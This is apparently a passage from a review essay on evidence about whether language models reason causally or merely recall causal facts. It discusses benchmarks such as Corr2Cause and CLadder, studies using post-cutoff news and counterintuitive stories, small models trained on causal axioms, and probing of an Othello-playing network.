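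### News from after the training cutoff

One way to prevent recall is to ask about events after the model's training text ends. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The four models they tested had known training cutoffs, the latest of which was August 2023. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background summary. In the harder set, the wrong options included false cause-effect pairs that GPT-3.5 had invented about the same article.

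They compared the results with three existing tests. COPA and e-CARE contain everyday causal questions, based on texts from before 2011 for COPA and before 2020 for e-CARE. ChatGPT wrote the scenarios in the third, CausalNet.

| Correct answers | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | 2024 news, easier | 2024 news, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 68% | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 78% | 86% | 72% | 65% |
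| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 81% | 90% | 73% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99% | 86% | 93% | 76% | 69% |

All four models did worst on the news. Chi and colleagues conclude that language models mainly do what they call level-1 reasoning, which is retrieving causal knowledge from their parameters and the given context, and that they cannot do level-2 reasoning, which is deducing new causal knowledge.

The drop is large, but the newness of the questions may not be the cause. Only Llama 2's scores fall steadily as the tests get newer, though Chi and colleagues describe this as the general pattern. The other three models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, so the difficulty of the questions must matter as well. The news questions may be harder or of lower quality. GPT-3.5 got only 73 and 67 per cent on questions it had written itself, which suggests that some of them have doubtful answers.

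The researchers checked a sample of 260 questions from the harder set by giving each to three volunteers with at least a master's degree. At least two of the three agreed with the official answer on 232 questions, and most disagreed with it on the other 28, about one in nine. The models still did poorly on the questions where most volunteers agreed with the official answer, so bad questions can't be the whole explanation. But the volunteers had to pass a qualifying test of 20 such questions, and 4 of the 17 applicants did not meet the requirements, which included 80 per cent accuracy, so the questions are evidently not trivial for educated people either.

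Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the news questions were new to the models by measuring the probabilities the models assigned to the least expected words. They assumed that unfamiliar text contains more words that a model rates as very unlikely. In their results, the least expected words were more probable in the news questions than in COPA or e-CARE. They interpreted this as a sign that the news questions were new, but under their assumption it suggests the opposite. The likely reason for the result is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the questions, produces predictable prose, so the measure is weak evidence about familiarity here. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models had not been trained on the articles.

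Even a new article can describe a familiar kind of event, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. A report that a storm closed a railway line in 2024 is new, but a model's training text already describes storms closing railway lines. Testing a model on articles published after its training text was collected can therefore rule out recall of the particular event, but not of the general pattern.

The background summaries raised the models' scores, so the models were using what they had just read as well as what they remembered. In a third set of questions, where between one and four of the options could be correct, GPT and Claude rarely chose a false cause. If only wrong choices counted as errors, they got roughly 75 and 85 per cent of the questions right, respectively. They mostly erred by missing some of the true causes, which would be surprising if they couldn't understand new causal claims.

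### Stories that contradict what a model expects

Researchers can also create conflicts between what a model recalls and what it reads. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) wrote stories around causal chains and asked models, mainly GPT-4o, whether one event in a story caused another. Each story contained all the information needed to answer.

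Some stories described effects before their causes. In one, a charity fundraiser succeeds because of an earlier wine tasting, which the organisers held because an art exhibition had drawn the right crowd. People who had not seen the underlying chains reconstructed them correctly from 98 of 100 randomly sampled stories. GPT-4o did very well when causes came first but much worse when effects came first, especially in long chains. It often treated events mentioned earlier in the story as causes of those mentioned later.

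Other stories went against common belief. In an invented one, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, which makes her happier and sharpens her mind. Yamin and colleagues also built stories from real sentences in CauseNet, where a chain of ordinary claims can connect unlikely things, such as stream bank erosion and higher prices. They compared 100 stories with such surprising relations to 100 without them.

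| Accuracy on stories made from real sentences | Relation fits expectations | Relation conflicts with expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Model reasons step by step first | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Answer taken from a causal graph that the model wrote | 97.9% | 93.2% |

The first row is strong evidence that models rely on recall. The model often answered from prior belief even though the story contained the relevant evidence. If it had only lacked evidence about stream banks and prices, it should have accepted the story's account.

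For the last row, the researchers asked the model to write out the whole causal graph of the story, and then read the answer off the graph themselves. Accuracy on the surprising relations rose from 52 to 93 per cent. Evidently the model could work out what the story implied from its premises, but usually didn't when asked directly. In the tests with reversed order, the model made most of the mistakes again when it was shown its own graph together with the story.

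All the stories with surprising relations described causes before effects, so a model could have produced the right graph by listing the events in the order they appeared. But GPT-4o also produced good graphs in separate tests that described effects first, where listing the events in order would have got the graph backwards. Stories that both had surprising relations and described effects first would have been a better test than either kind alone.

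Recall is a sensible way to answer a bare question about smoking and cancer, and it works better when the training text often states the link. The correlation between frequency and accuracy therefore doesn't show that models can only recall. The stories show that models had another method, at least for simple chains, but used it too rarely.

### Causal diagrams from research papers

The models in these studies are from 2024 or earlier. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) survey the evaluations in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* and report that newer models have high accuracy on brief questions about causes and on CRASS, a test of what would have happened if a single premise had been different. The models' performance drops sharply on CRAB, a test based on news events, when a long text gives several causes and the model must judge how much each contributed.

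They also report that the GPT models of 2023 tended to identify causes where there were none. One explanation they offer is that writers mark causal relations with words like "therefore" but rarely point out that two events are unrelated. If so, recall biases a model toward finding causes, because the training text contains thousands of sentences saying that smoking causes cancer but few saying that buying an umbrella doesn't cause a football team to lose.

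In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a much harder task. They collected 292 research papers, each built around one causal diagram, removed the diagram and explicit references to it, and asked the models to reconstruct it from the text. The papers average about 40,000 characters, and a typical diagram has 25 variables and 37 arrows.

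Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F₁ score, 0.535, followed by GPT 5.2 with 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.501. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.295. When the researchers supplied the names of all the variables, leaving only the arrows to find, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.551. They conclude that the models struggle mainly with causal reasoning rather than with identifying the variables.

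DeepSeek R1 failed badly on a paper about farming in China's Qinba Mountains. The paper says that land and climate are the fundamental conditions for agricultural production, and its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to total grain output. R1 mentioned rainfall while reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph. It also connected arable land to cash crops and added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops that has no basis in the diagram.

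Between 85 and 90 per cent of the arrows that models proposed had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33 per cent matched arrows in the source paper. Fewer than 1.1 per cent of the matched arrows pointed the wrong way. With 25 variables there are 600 possible arrows, and a paper includes about 37 of them, chosen to suit its purpose. A model that proposes other reasonable arrows loses points for not guessing that choice. Saklad and colleagues include a human expert's attempt, which they say shows the task is manageable, but a single case can't show how closely two experts would usually agree.

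Scores for the papers that mentioned the fewest of the diagram's variables were roughly half those for the papers that mentioned the most. This doesn't show that the models depend on explicit causal statements, because the researchers measured whether the variables appeared in the text, not whether the text stated the relations between them. The lower scores may instead reflect variables missing from the text, which no reader could be expected to name.

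All 292 papers in the test are open access, so many of them were probably in the models' training text. If a model could recall any paper it had been trained on, it should have reproduced many of the diagrams almost perfectly. On average, the models did not come close. This may be because diagrams are usually images, which text-only training would miss, or because a model seldom memorises a paper that appeared only a few times in its training text.

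## Can models draw causal conclusions that no text states?

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called Corr2Cause. Its variables are only letters, so a model can't answer from what it remembers about them. Each question lists which of a few variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation, and the model has to decide whether that relation follows.

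### Working out causes from correlations

Suppose there are only three variables. A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. Does A cause C?

It does, and so does B. There can't be an arrow between A and B, because it would make them correlated. The correlation between A and C must then come from an arrow between those two, since the only other route runs through B. For the same reason, there must be an arrow between B and C. This leaves four possibilities:

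- A → C → B: A affects B through C, so A and B would be correlated.
- B → C → A: B affects A through C, so they would again be correlated.
- A ← C → B: C is a common cause of A and B, so they would be correlated.
- A → C ← B: A and B share only an effect, so they are independent.

Only the last of these fits. In the world of the three coins, for example, wealth and the coin E1, which could stand for a national sweet tooth, are independent, and both are associated with high chocolate consumption. Someone with a table of these three variables could conclude that wealth and E1 both cause chocolate consumption, even though nobody had intervened on anything.

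This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the argument depends on two causal assumptions. The first is that there are no hidden common causes, which Jin and colleagues express by calling the variables a "closed system". If there were hidden common causes, one could affect both A and C and another could affect both B and C, so A would correlate with C without affecting it.

The second assumption, called faithfulness, is that no effects cancel out by accident. Suppose exercise increases people's appetite, appetite increases their weight, and exercise burns off exactly as much as the extra meals add. Exercise then correlates with appetite, and appetite correlates with weight, but exercise is independent of weight. Using the argument above, we would conclude that weight causes appetite, when in fact appetite causes weight. Jin and colleagues consider the assumption sound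 for most real situations.

The premises often fit more than one causal graph. If A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C, then A may cause B through C, B may cause A through C, or C may cause both, so it doesn't follow that A causes C. In Corr2Cause, the right answer is yes only if the proposed relation holds in every causal graph that fits the premises. The answer is yes for about 19 per cent of its 208,000 questions, which involve two to six variables.

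### From guessing to following a procedure

The models of 2023 performed close to chance. GPT-4's F₁ score was 0.29, compared with 0.20 for a coin toss and 0.26 for a version of GPT-3 that answered yes to every question. GPT-4 answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly, while answering no every time would have been correct for 85 per cent. The highest F₁ score among the 17 models was 0.33, from a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

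Jin and colleagues then trained models on about 206,000 of the questions with their answers. The models' scores rose sharply, but fell again when the researchers reworded the proposed relation or reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

| F₁ score after training on Corr2Cause | Original test | Reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
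| Llama 2 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The argument about A, B and C does not depend on the letters, so renaming the variables would not affect a model that had learned to make that argument. These models had evidently relied partly on the letters and the phrasing. They still did better than guessing, so some of what they had learned still applied. The drop also varied by type of question. After the renaming, RoBERTa scored 0.75 on whether one variable directly causes another, but only 0.29 on one of the two types of question about indirect causes.

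Later models did better without any such training. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested two models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65. The prompt told them to use the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, and listed its steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables, then remove the connection between any two that are independent, either outright or once other variables are known.
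2. Find every case like A → C ← B, where two unconnected variables are both connected to a third that does not make them independent.
3. Work out any other arrows that follow, given that the graph has no cycles and no further cases of this kind.
4. Check whether the proposed relation holds in every graph that remains.

When the researchers gave each step its own prompt and passed each result to the next, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.80, so the models' mistakes came partly from failing to follow a long procedure. Because the prompts contained the method, these results show that the models could apply it to new premises, but not that they would have produced it without being given it. The questions had also been public since 2023, so either model may have been trained on some of them.

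### Coffee, full moons and zory

Jin also led the work on CLadder (2023), the benchmark in which Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with X1 and X2. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts with a causal graph of yes-or-no variables and their probabilities. A program calculates the answer from these and fills in a template to write the question in English.

The questions cover all three rungs of the ladder of causation. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which used all 10,112 questions, gives this example from the second rung: would students' test scores improve if someone made them drink coffee before an exam?

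The questions also vary in subject matter. Commonsense questions use familiar causal relations. Anti-commonsense questions relate familiar things in absurd ways, such as a full moon affecting the vaccination rate. Nonsense questions use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet".

A made-up question shows what the second rung can require. Wibl affects both zory and gwet, and zory affects gwet. Half of all people have wibl, and 80 per cent of them have zory, compared with 20 per cent of the rest.

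| Share of people with gwet | With zory | Without zory |
|---|---|---|
| People with wibl | 70% | 80% |
| People without wibl | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% |

Would giving people zory make gwet more likely? The answer is no, even though people who have zory have gwet more often, mainly because they tend to have wibl. If everyone got zory, half the population would have a 70 per cent chance of gwet and half a 20 per cent chance, which averages 45 per cent. If nobody had zory, the average would be 55 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

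Babu Shrestha and two co-authors tested 13 models on 1,000 commonsense questions from CLadder. They used GPT-4o to write an anti-commonsense version and a nonsense version of each question, then checked the results by hand. In one example, smoking affects ice cream sales instead of lung cancer.

| Correct answers | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 57% | 58% |
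| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Average of all 13 models | 77% | 76% | 74% |

If the models had mostly relied on remembered facts about smoking, they should have done much worse on the other two versions. Llama 3.1 8B did, falling almost to chance on the nonsense version, but the stronger models lost little or nothing. Yu and Zhou had found that removing the names had a larger effect, but their models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Here the models could write it out before answering yes or no.

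The researchers also classified 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. The model misunderstood the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, relied on intuition instead of calculating in 23, and copied the wrong figures in 8. The smaller GPT-4o mini relied on intuition in 40 of its 100 wrong answers. Counterfactual questions were the hardest. The 13 models averaged 67 per cent on the commonsense ones, compared with 84 per cent on each of the lower rungs.

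### Correct answers without the causal graph

The similar scores on the three versions rule out only one shortcut, relying on prior knowledge of the variables. Replacing "lung cancer" with "ice cream sales" doesn't change the numbers or the sentence patterns, which a model could still exploit.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such patterns in 9,866 new questions from CLadder's generator. In questions about whether an intervention makes an outcome more likely, they could predict nearly every answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question said "increase" or "decrease". This worked even for questions with as many as seven probabilities. The zory question has the same weakness, because anyone who compares only the 20 and the 30 per cent for people without wibl will correctly answer no.

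Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that cannot reason, on surface features of the questions. It got 87 per cent right, about the same as current language models, though the best reasoning models now often exceed 90 per cent. They also trained four open language models that had probably never encountered CLadder. Accuracy started between 52 and 64 per cent, then passed 80 per cent after 2,000 examples and 94 per cent after 16,000. CLadder has been widely copied online, so Clarke and colleagues think commercial models have probably learned these surface patterns from their training data. Babu Shrestha and colleagues had found no sign that their models had memorised the questions, but a model can learn a pattern without memorising any question that contains it.

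Clarke and colleagues also removed the sentences describing the causal graph. Without them, there is often no right answer. If zory causes wibl, rather than the reverse, the table stays the same, but wibl is now part of how zory affects gwet, so giving everyone zory would raise the share with gwet from 40 to 60 per cent. The correct answer can therefore be yes or no for the same table, depending on which causes the other. Yet when the researchers removed the graph, the background sentences or both, the overall accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

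This is strong evidence that a high score on CLadder does not require reasoning from the graph, but weaker evidence that the models ignore the graph when they have it. A CLadder question normally supplies the numbers that the correct calculation uses, so an expert could often guess the graph from them. Comparing two probabilities is also the correct method when there is no confounder. It would help to know whether removing the graph lowered accuracy more on questions about zory than on questions about smoking, where a model could fill in the graph from memory.

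Clarke and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, another test whose questions are similar in design and phrasing. This is the hardest finding to explain away, because a model with a general method for such questions should have done well on both tests.

Models no longer score near chance on Corr2Cause and CLadder, as they did in 2023, but the underlying weakness may remain. What models learn about one set of questions still seems to transfer poorly to a similar set, as it did when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet. The evidence of progress is better on Corr2Cause, where the models had to follow a procedure through several steps. However, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both date from January 2025, and newer models may do better still. A good new test would contain many questions on which the easy comparison gives the wrong answer.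 *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) presents a benchmark of statistical pitfalls in causal inference, including the one in its title, where hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming.

### Two causes of one effect

People do not set a high standard on problems like these. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect (A → C ← B). In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Other participants read the same story with some of the highs and lows swapped, so that prior knowledge of sociology would help little. People and models were given some facts about a society and rated how likely another was, from 0 to 100.

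One test was whether people and models treated the causes as independent. If we know nothing about a society's mobility, learning that it has little interest in religion should not change our estimate of its urbanisation. People wrongly raised their estimates, and GPT-3.5 raised its estimates even more. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly left theirs unchanged.

Another test was for a pattern called explaining away. Suppose half of all societies have each cause, and either cause is always enough to produce high mobility, which never occurs otherwise. Then:

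- Two thirds of the societies with high mobility are highly urbanised.
- If a society with high mobility also has low interest in religion, the probability that it is highly urbanised falls to one half, because the other cause already accounts for the mobility.
- If its interest in religion is normal, it must be highly urbanised, because nothing else could have caused the mobility.

People correctly lowered their ratings when the other cause was present and raised them when it was absent, but not by much. None of the models clearly made both changes. Gemini clearly lowered its rating when the other cause was present but barely raised it when the cause was absent. GPT-4o and Claude raised theirs a lot when it was absent, but when it was present, GPT-4o's rating fell only slightly and Claude's rose.

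Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal model to each set of ratings, choosing the probabilities that matched best. The correlation between the ratings and the fitted model was 0.88 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for people and 0.50 for GPT-3.5. It measures how closely the ratings fit some causal model of the right shape. The comparison may exaggerate the lead of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude over people, because people answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their ratings towards the middle. Still, the result is evidence that these language models do more than repeat causal statements, since they had to combine premises that the researchers had varied. They did this about as well as students do, but made different mistakes.

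### Which sequence came first?

In all these tests, the question states the correlations or the causal relations in words. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026) uses raw data instead. The motivating case is a telephone network in which two devices each emit a series of alarms, and an engineer wants to know which device caused the other's trouble. The model gets two strings of arbitrary symbols and no information about what they stand for.

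For the artificial data, a randomly built machine produced a string X, and a second one converted X into another string Y, so X caused Y. When asked which string was the cause, Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered correctly 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then stopped asking and looked at how well a model predicted the strings. From the probabilities it assigned, they calculated a score for each causal direction:

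score(X → Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X)

score(Y → X) = −log P(Y) − log P(X | Y)

A lower score means that the model predicted the two strings more easily in that order, and the method takes the first string in that order as the cause. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters gave the right answer 92 per cent of the time when the researchers showed it each string twice and averaged the scores over 1,111 random choices of symbols. With the original symbols, accuracy never exceeded 62 per cent at any string length, because the model had biases about particular letters and digits that were unrelated to the data.

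On 49 pairs of real measurements from computer systems, such as processor load and network traffic, the method was right 61 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the system. (The paper's text and table give slightly different figures.) Three standard statistical methods were right 34 to 57 per cent of the time, although they used the original measurements instead of a simplified string.

It is a little surprising that this method works. P(X) × P(Y | X) equals P(Y) × P(X | Y), so a predictor with exact probabilities for every pair of strings would give both directions the same score. The method must therefore depend on the model predicting imperfectly, but more accurately in the causal order. The artificial data may have made this easy, since Y was always an exact function of X.

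The method also assumes that one variable causes the other. Given chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, it would wrongly name one of them as the cause.

Within these limits, this is causal discovery in the strict sense, because no text states which string is the cause and the answer depends on the data. The researchers contributed the rule for comparing the scores, but the predictions came from a base model, which had acquired the necessary skill by pretraining alone. The Llama models had useful information that they didn't use when asked directly, just as GPT-4o could write out the causal graph of a story and still answer wrongly about it.

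### Textbook rules and knowledge of the world

One could object that even perfect scores on Corr2Cause and CLadder show only a mastery of textbook rules. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a closed setting, in which the question supplies the causal graph and all the numbers. An ordinary program can then compute the answer. DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, contains the rules needed to do this, but nobody would say that it has a causal model of smoking. When Babu Shrestha and co-authors let GPT-4o write code for DoWhy, the model's accuracy on commonsense counterfactual questions rose from 70 to 92 per cent.

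The natural reply is that having a causal model partly means being able to apply such rules to new cases. Someone who knew every arrow in a causal graph but couldn't work out the effect of an intervention would have only a list of facts. A person might also use the argument about A, B and C to learn about the world, not just to pass exams.

A causal model of medicine requires facts about drugs and diseases and a way to work out what follows from them. Each side seems right about one of these requirements. Tests of recall measure whether a language model knows the facts, and tests of derivation measure whether it can draw conclusions from given facts, but a model could do well on both and still fail to combine the two abilities.

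It is also unclear how much of this ability comes from reading text. Apart from the base model that compared strings, the recent models with good results were all post-trained. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. V3 answered 63 per cent of the commonsense counterfactual questions correctly, and R1 answered 82 per cent. Both models may have learned the rules from text, but the extra reinforcement learning apparently helped R1 apply them. Training models from scratch on only causal axioms is a cleaner test of whether text can teach the rules.

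A better test of the two halves together would supply the numbers but leave out the graph. Suppose that in the earlier table about zory, zory is a drug and gwet is recovery. If wibl means being under forty, the drug can't have caused it, so it must be a confounder, and the drug does harm. If wibl means having low blood pressure a week after treatment, the drug may well have caused it, and then the drug helps. The numbers are the same in both cases, and no textbook contains either answer. A model would need to know that drugs can change blood pressure but not age, and to see that this reverses the conclusion.

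## What do models trained on fully known data show?

The models that do best on causal questions are poor evidence about what models can learn from text alone, because their developers rarely publish the training text. For example, when o3-mini applies the PC algorithm correctly, nobody outside OpenAI can check how many worked examples of the algorithm were in its training text.

Post-training is another difficulty, because reinforcement learning is not passive. A model that can also run code during training changes something and then observes the result.

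How much this matters depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only makes it use more reliably what it had already learned from text. Suppose a base model writes a correct causal argument in 2 of 100 attempts. Rewarding right answers could raise this to 90 without teaching the model any argument it couldn't already produce, and its ability would then come mostly from pretraining.

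*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this second view. It concludes that current methods, which reward answers that a program can check, produce no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the trained models' abilities remain limited by those of their base models. One explanation it suggests is that these methods lack repeated interaction with an environment, so the limit may not apply to models trained as agents. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training that follows a curriculum, so the question seems to be open.

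On counterfactual questions, DeepSeek R1 beat V3, which had much less reinforcement learning. This fits either view, because V3 might have produced equally good arguments now and then. To settle this, somebody would have to read V3's arguments and not just check its answers, because a model that guesses between yes and no will soon get the right answer if it has many attempts at each question.

A cleaner approach is to train a small model from scratch and control everything in its training data.

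### Learning a causal rule from examples

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The rule fails when effects happen to cancel out, so they assumed that this doesn't occur. The model had 67 million parameters with random starting values, so it had no facts about causes to recall. They used about 175,000 short training examples, such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The variable names were random strings of one to three characters, and each chain had three to six variables.

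In one version of the training data, every chain ran from the first variable to the last. In another, about a quarter of the chains had some arrows reversed at random. The researchers then tested the networks on longer chains, branching graphs and longer names.

| Correct answers (guessing gives about 50%) | Trained on forward chains only | Trained on mixed chains | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chains of 15 variables | 79% | 78% | 89% |
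| Chains of 15 with some arrows reversed | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| Chains of 6 with every arrow reversed | 20% | 98% | 92% |
| Branching graphs of 12 variables | 62% | 68% | 86% |
| Forward chains of 6 with longer names | 64% | 50% | 100% |

Both small networks did well on forward chains more than twice as long as any in their training data, so they had not simply memorised examples. But the network trained only on forward chains did far worse than guessing when every arrow was reversed. It had probably learned something like "whatever the text mentions first is the cause". This rule is always right on forward chains, but in a reversed chain of six variables it gives the wrong answer for 14 of the 15 pairs. For example, "B causes A. C causes B." mentions A before C, although C causes A. GPT-4o made a similar mistake with stories that described effects before their causes.

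Mixed training fixed this, but the 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The training data must have included some fully reversed chains, though the paper presents that structure as absent, because reversing arrows at random sometimes reverses all of them. The researchers counted around 12,000 such chains in another of their mixed training sets.

The last row is more worrying because the network with mixed training did no better than guessing when names were longer, even though the length of a name doesn't affect what causes what. Networks that represented word order differently did much better with long names, so the failure is partly due to the network's design. Still, the network had not quite learned the rule shown in its training data.

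Vashishtha and colleagues also trained an existing Llama model further on their examples. Its F₁ score on Corr2Cause, whose questions require more than this one rule, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. The training transferred to a different task, although 0.37 is still low.

These results show that examples in text can teach a model a causal rule well enough for it to handle somewhat harder cases. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to reason about causal graphs from similar, messier examples on the web. This is plausible, but they adjusted their own network only on its yes-or-no answers, whereas a model learning from web text is trained to predict every word. They chose this method because it looked more promising in early tests. The experiment also suggests that variety in the training text matters, because a model whose text nearly always put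 causes first could learn word order instead of causation and still predict that text very well.

### When correlations and experiments disagree

Knowing that causes form chains doesn't help a reader decide whether a confounder explains a correlation. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studies this problem with artificial worlds in which a model sees both observations and experiments. The paper is an unreviewed preprint about small models whose data are lists of numbers, not prose.

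Each world is an SCM with 5 to 12 variables. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder pushes X up and Y down, so X and Y are negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y. Each prompt contains a few records from one world and a question about what Y would be if somebody set X to a certain value. Xun asked about five values of X to see whether the model's answers rose, fell or stayed almost flat as X increased.

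He trained separate models of about 26 million parameters for three kinds of prompts. The first kind had only observational records, the second had four observational records and two from experiments on X, and the third had only records from experiments on X. In training, all the models learned to answer with the results of interventions.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost flat | Reversed |
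|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experimental only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. With a hidden confounder, observational records can't reveal the effect of X, as expected from the causal hierarchy theorem. For most pairs of variables in training, the correlation pointed in the right direction, so even a perfect reasoner would have followed it and been wrong in these specially chosen worlds. This also explains why, when Xun varied the share of interventional examples in training from none to all, larger shares did not make models any better at getting the direction right with only observational records in the prompt.

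The prompts in the second row did contain experiments, but the model mostly failed to use them, rather like the reader who pools found and assigned countries and gets 0.475 instead of 1/4. Giving it four experimental records instead of two didn't help. But when Xun removed the observational records from the prompt, the same model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds without further training. Replacing the observational numbers with zeros raised the number of right answers from 16 to 25 out of 33. The model had apparently learned to use experiments, but the correlations in the observational records kept it from doing so.

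The true effect was positive in all 50 test worlds and throughout the training data, so a model that always answered "raising X raises Y" would have had a perfect score. Xun found this bias when he converted questions from CLadder into his format. In 27 of the converted worlds the true effect was negative, and the model trained only on experiments got the direction wrong in 24 of them. The 41 correct answers therefore overstate how much the model could infer from the experiments. Some of the recovery after he removed the observational records may also have come from the model going back to answering "up" by default.

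He then retrained the models on worlds with effects in both directions, which is the better experiment. On worlds of this type, the answers from the model with only experimental records changed with X in the right direction, by 74 per cent of the true amount on average. The figure for the model with both kinds of record was −6 per cent, so it had learned practically nothing from the experiments. The contrast between the two kinds of prompt therefore remained. Both retrained models were also still biased towards positive answers on the questions from CLadder.

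A check with larger models, of 0.93 billion parameters each, gave a similar contrast. The model trained on mixed records reversed the direction in 14 of the 44 worlds where its answers were readable, compared with 3 of 50 for the model trained only on experimental records. But the second model got only 14 of the 50 right, because most of its answers were almost flat. It had learned less than the small model did from the same number of training steps, so the check is weak evidence about what happens as models grow.

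A large language model asked about chocolate has been trained on thousands of passages about our world, including arguments about which evidence to trust, so it doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar world from six records. Still, Xun's results make it doubtful that adding more reports of experiments to the training text would be enough. They also suggest that a prompt full of correlational findings could stop a model from using an experimental result that it would otherwise have used correctly.

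### An Othello board inside a network

The evidence so far has been about models' answers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) instead looked inside a network to see whether it had a model of what its training data described.

The researchers chose Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour. They wrote each game as a list of the squares where the players placed their discs. The list doesn't give the discs' colours, and a disc may change colour several times, so working out the current board takes some calculation.

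The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that began with one particular move, out of four possible openings, and trained the network again. The error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

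They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to guess the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when the first network was untrained. The trained network therefore contained information about the board, but it might not have used that information to choose moves.

Li and colleagues tested that by altering the network's internal activity partway through its calculation until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then let the calculation continue. If the network used the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board, and it did. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average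 fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The results on impossible boards are especially good evidence that the network was not merely repeating its training data. No sequence of moves in that data leads to such a board, so the network had no continuations to copy. It had learned, from a record of other players' moves alone, how the board determines which moves are legal.

Othello is an unusually easy world to learn, though, because the moves determine the board completely and no hidden variable can confound anything. The moves in these games were also random, which makes the training data resemble a huge randomised experiment. Ordinary text omits a great deal and describes people who acted for reasons rather than at random.

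Later papers disagree about how good the internal board is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that networks trained on Othello games learn the game's structure and rules instead of memorising patterns. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites other work that describes the board inside the original network as fragmented.

### Good directions without a map

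Legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without keeping track of anything.

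"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations should be possible after both, and a network with a correct model should treat the two alike. The paper applies this test to the Othello networks and to new networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two points, some from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and some from random wandering.

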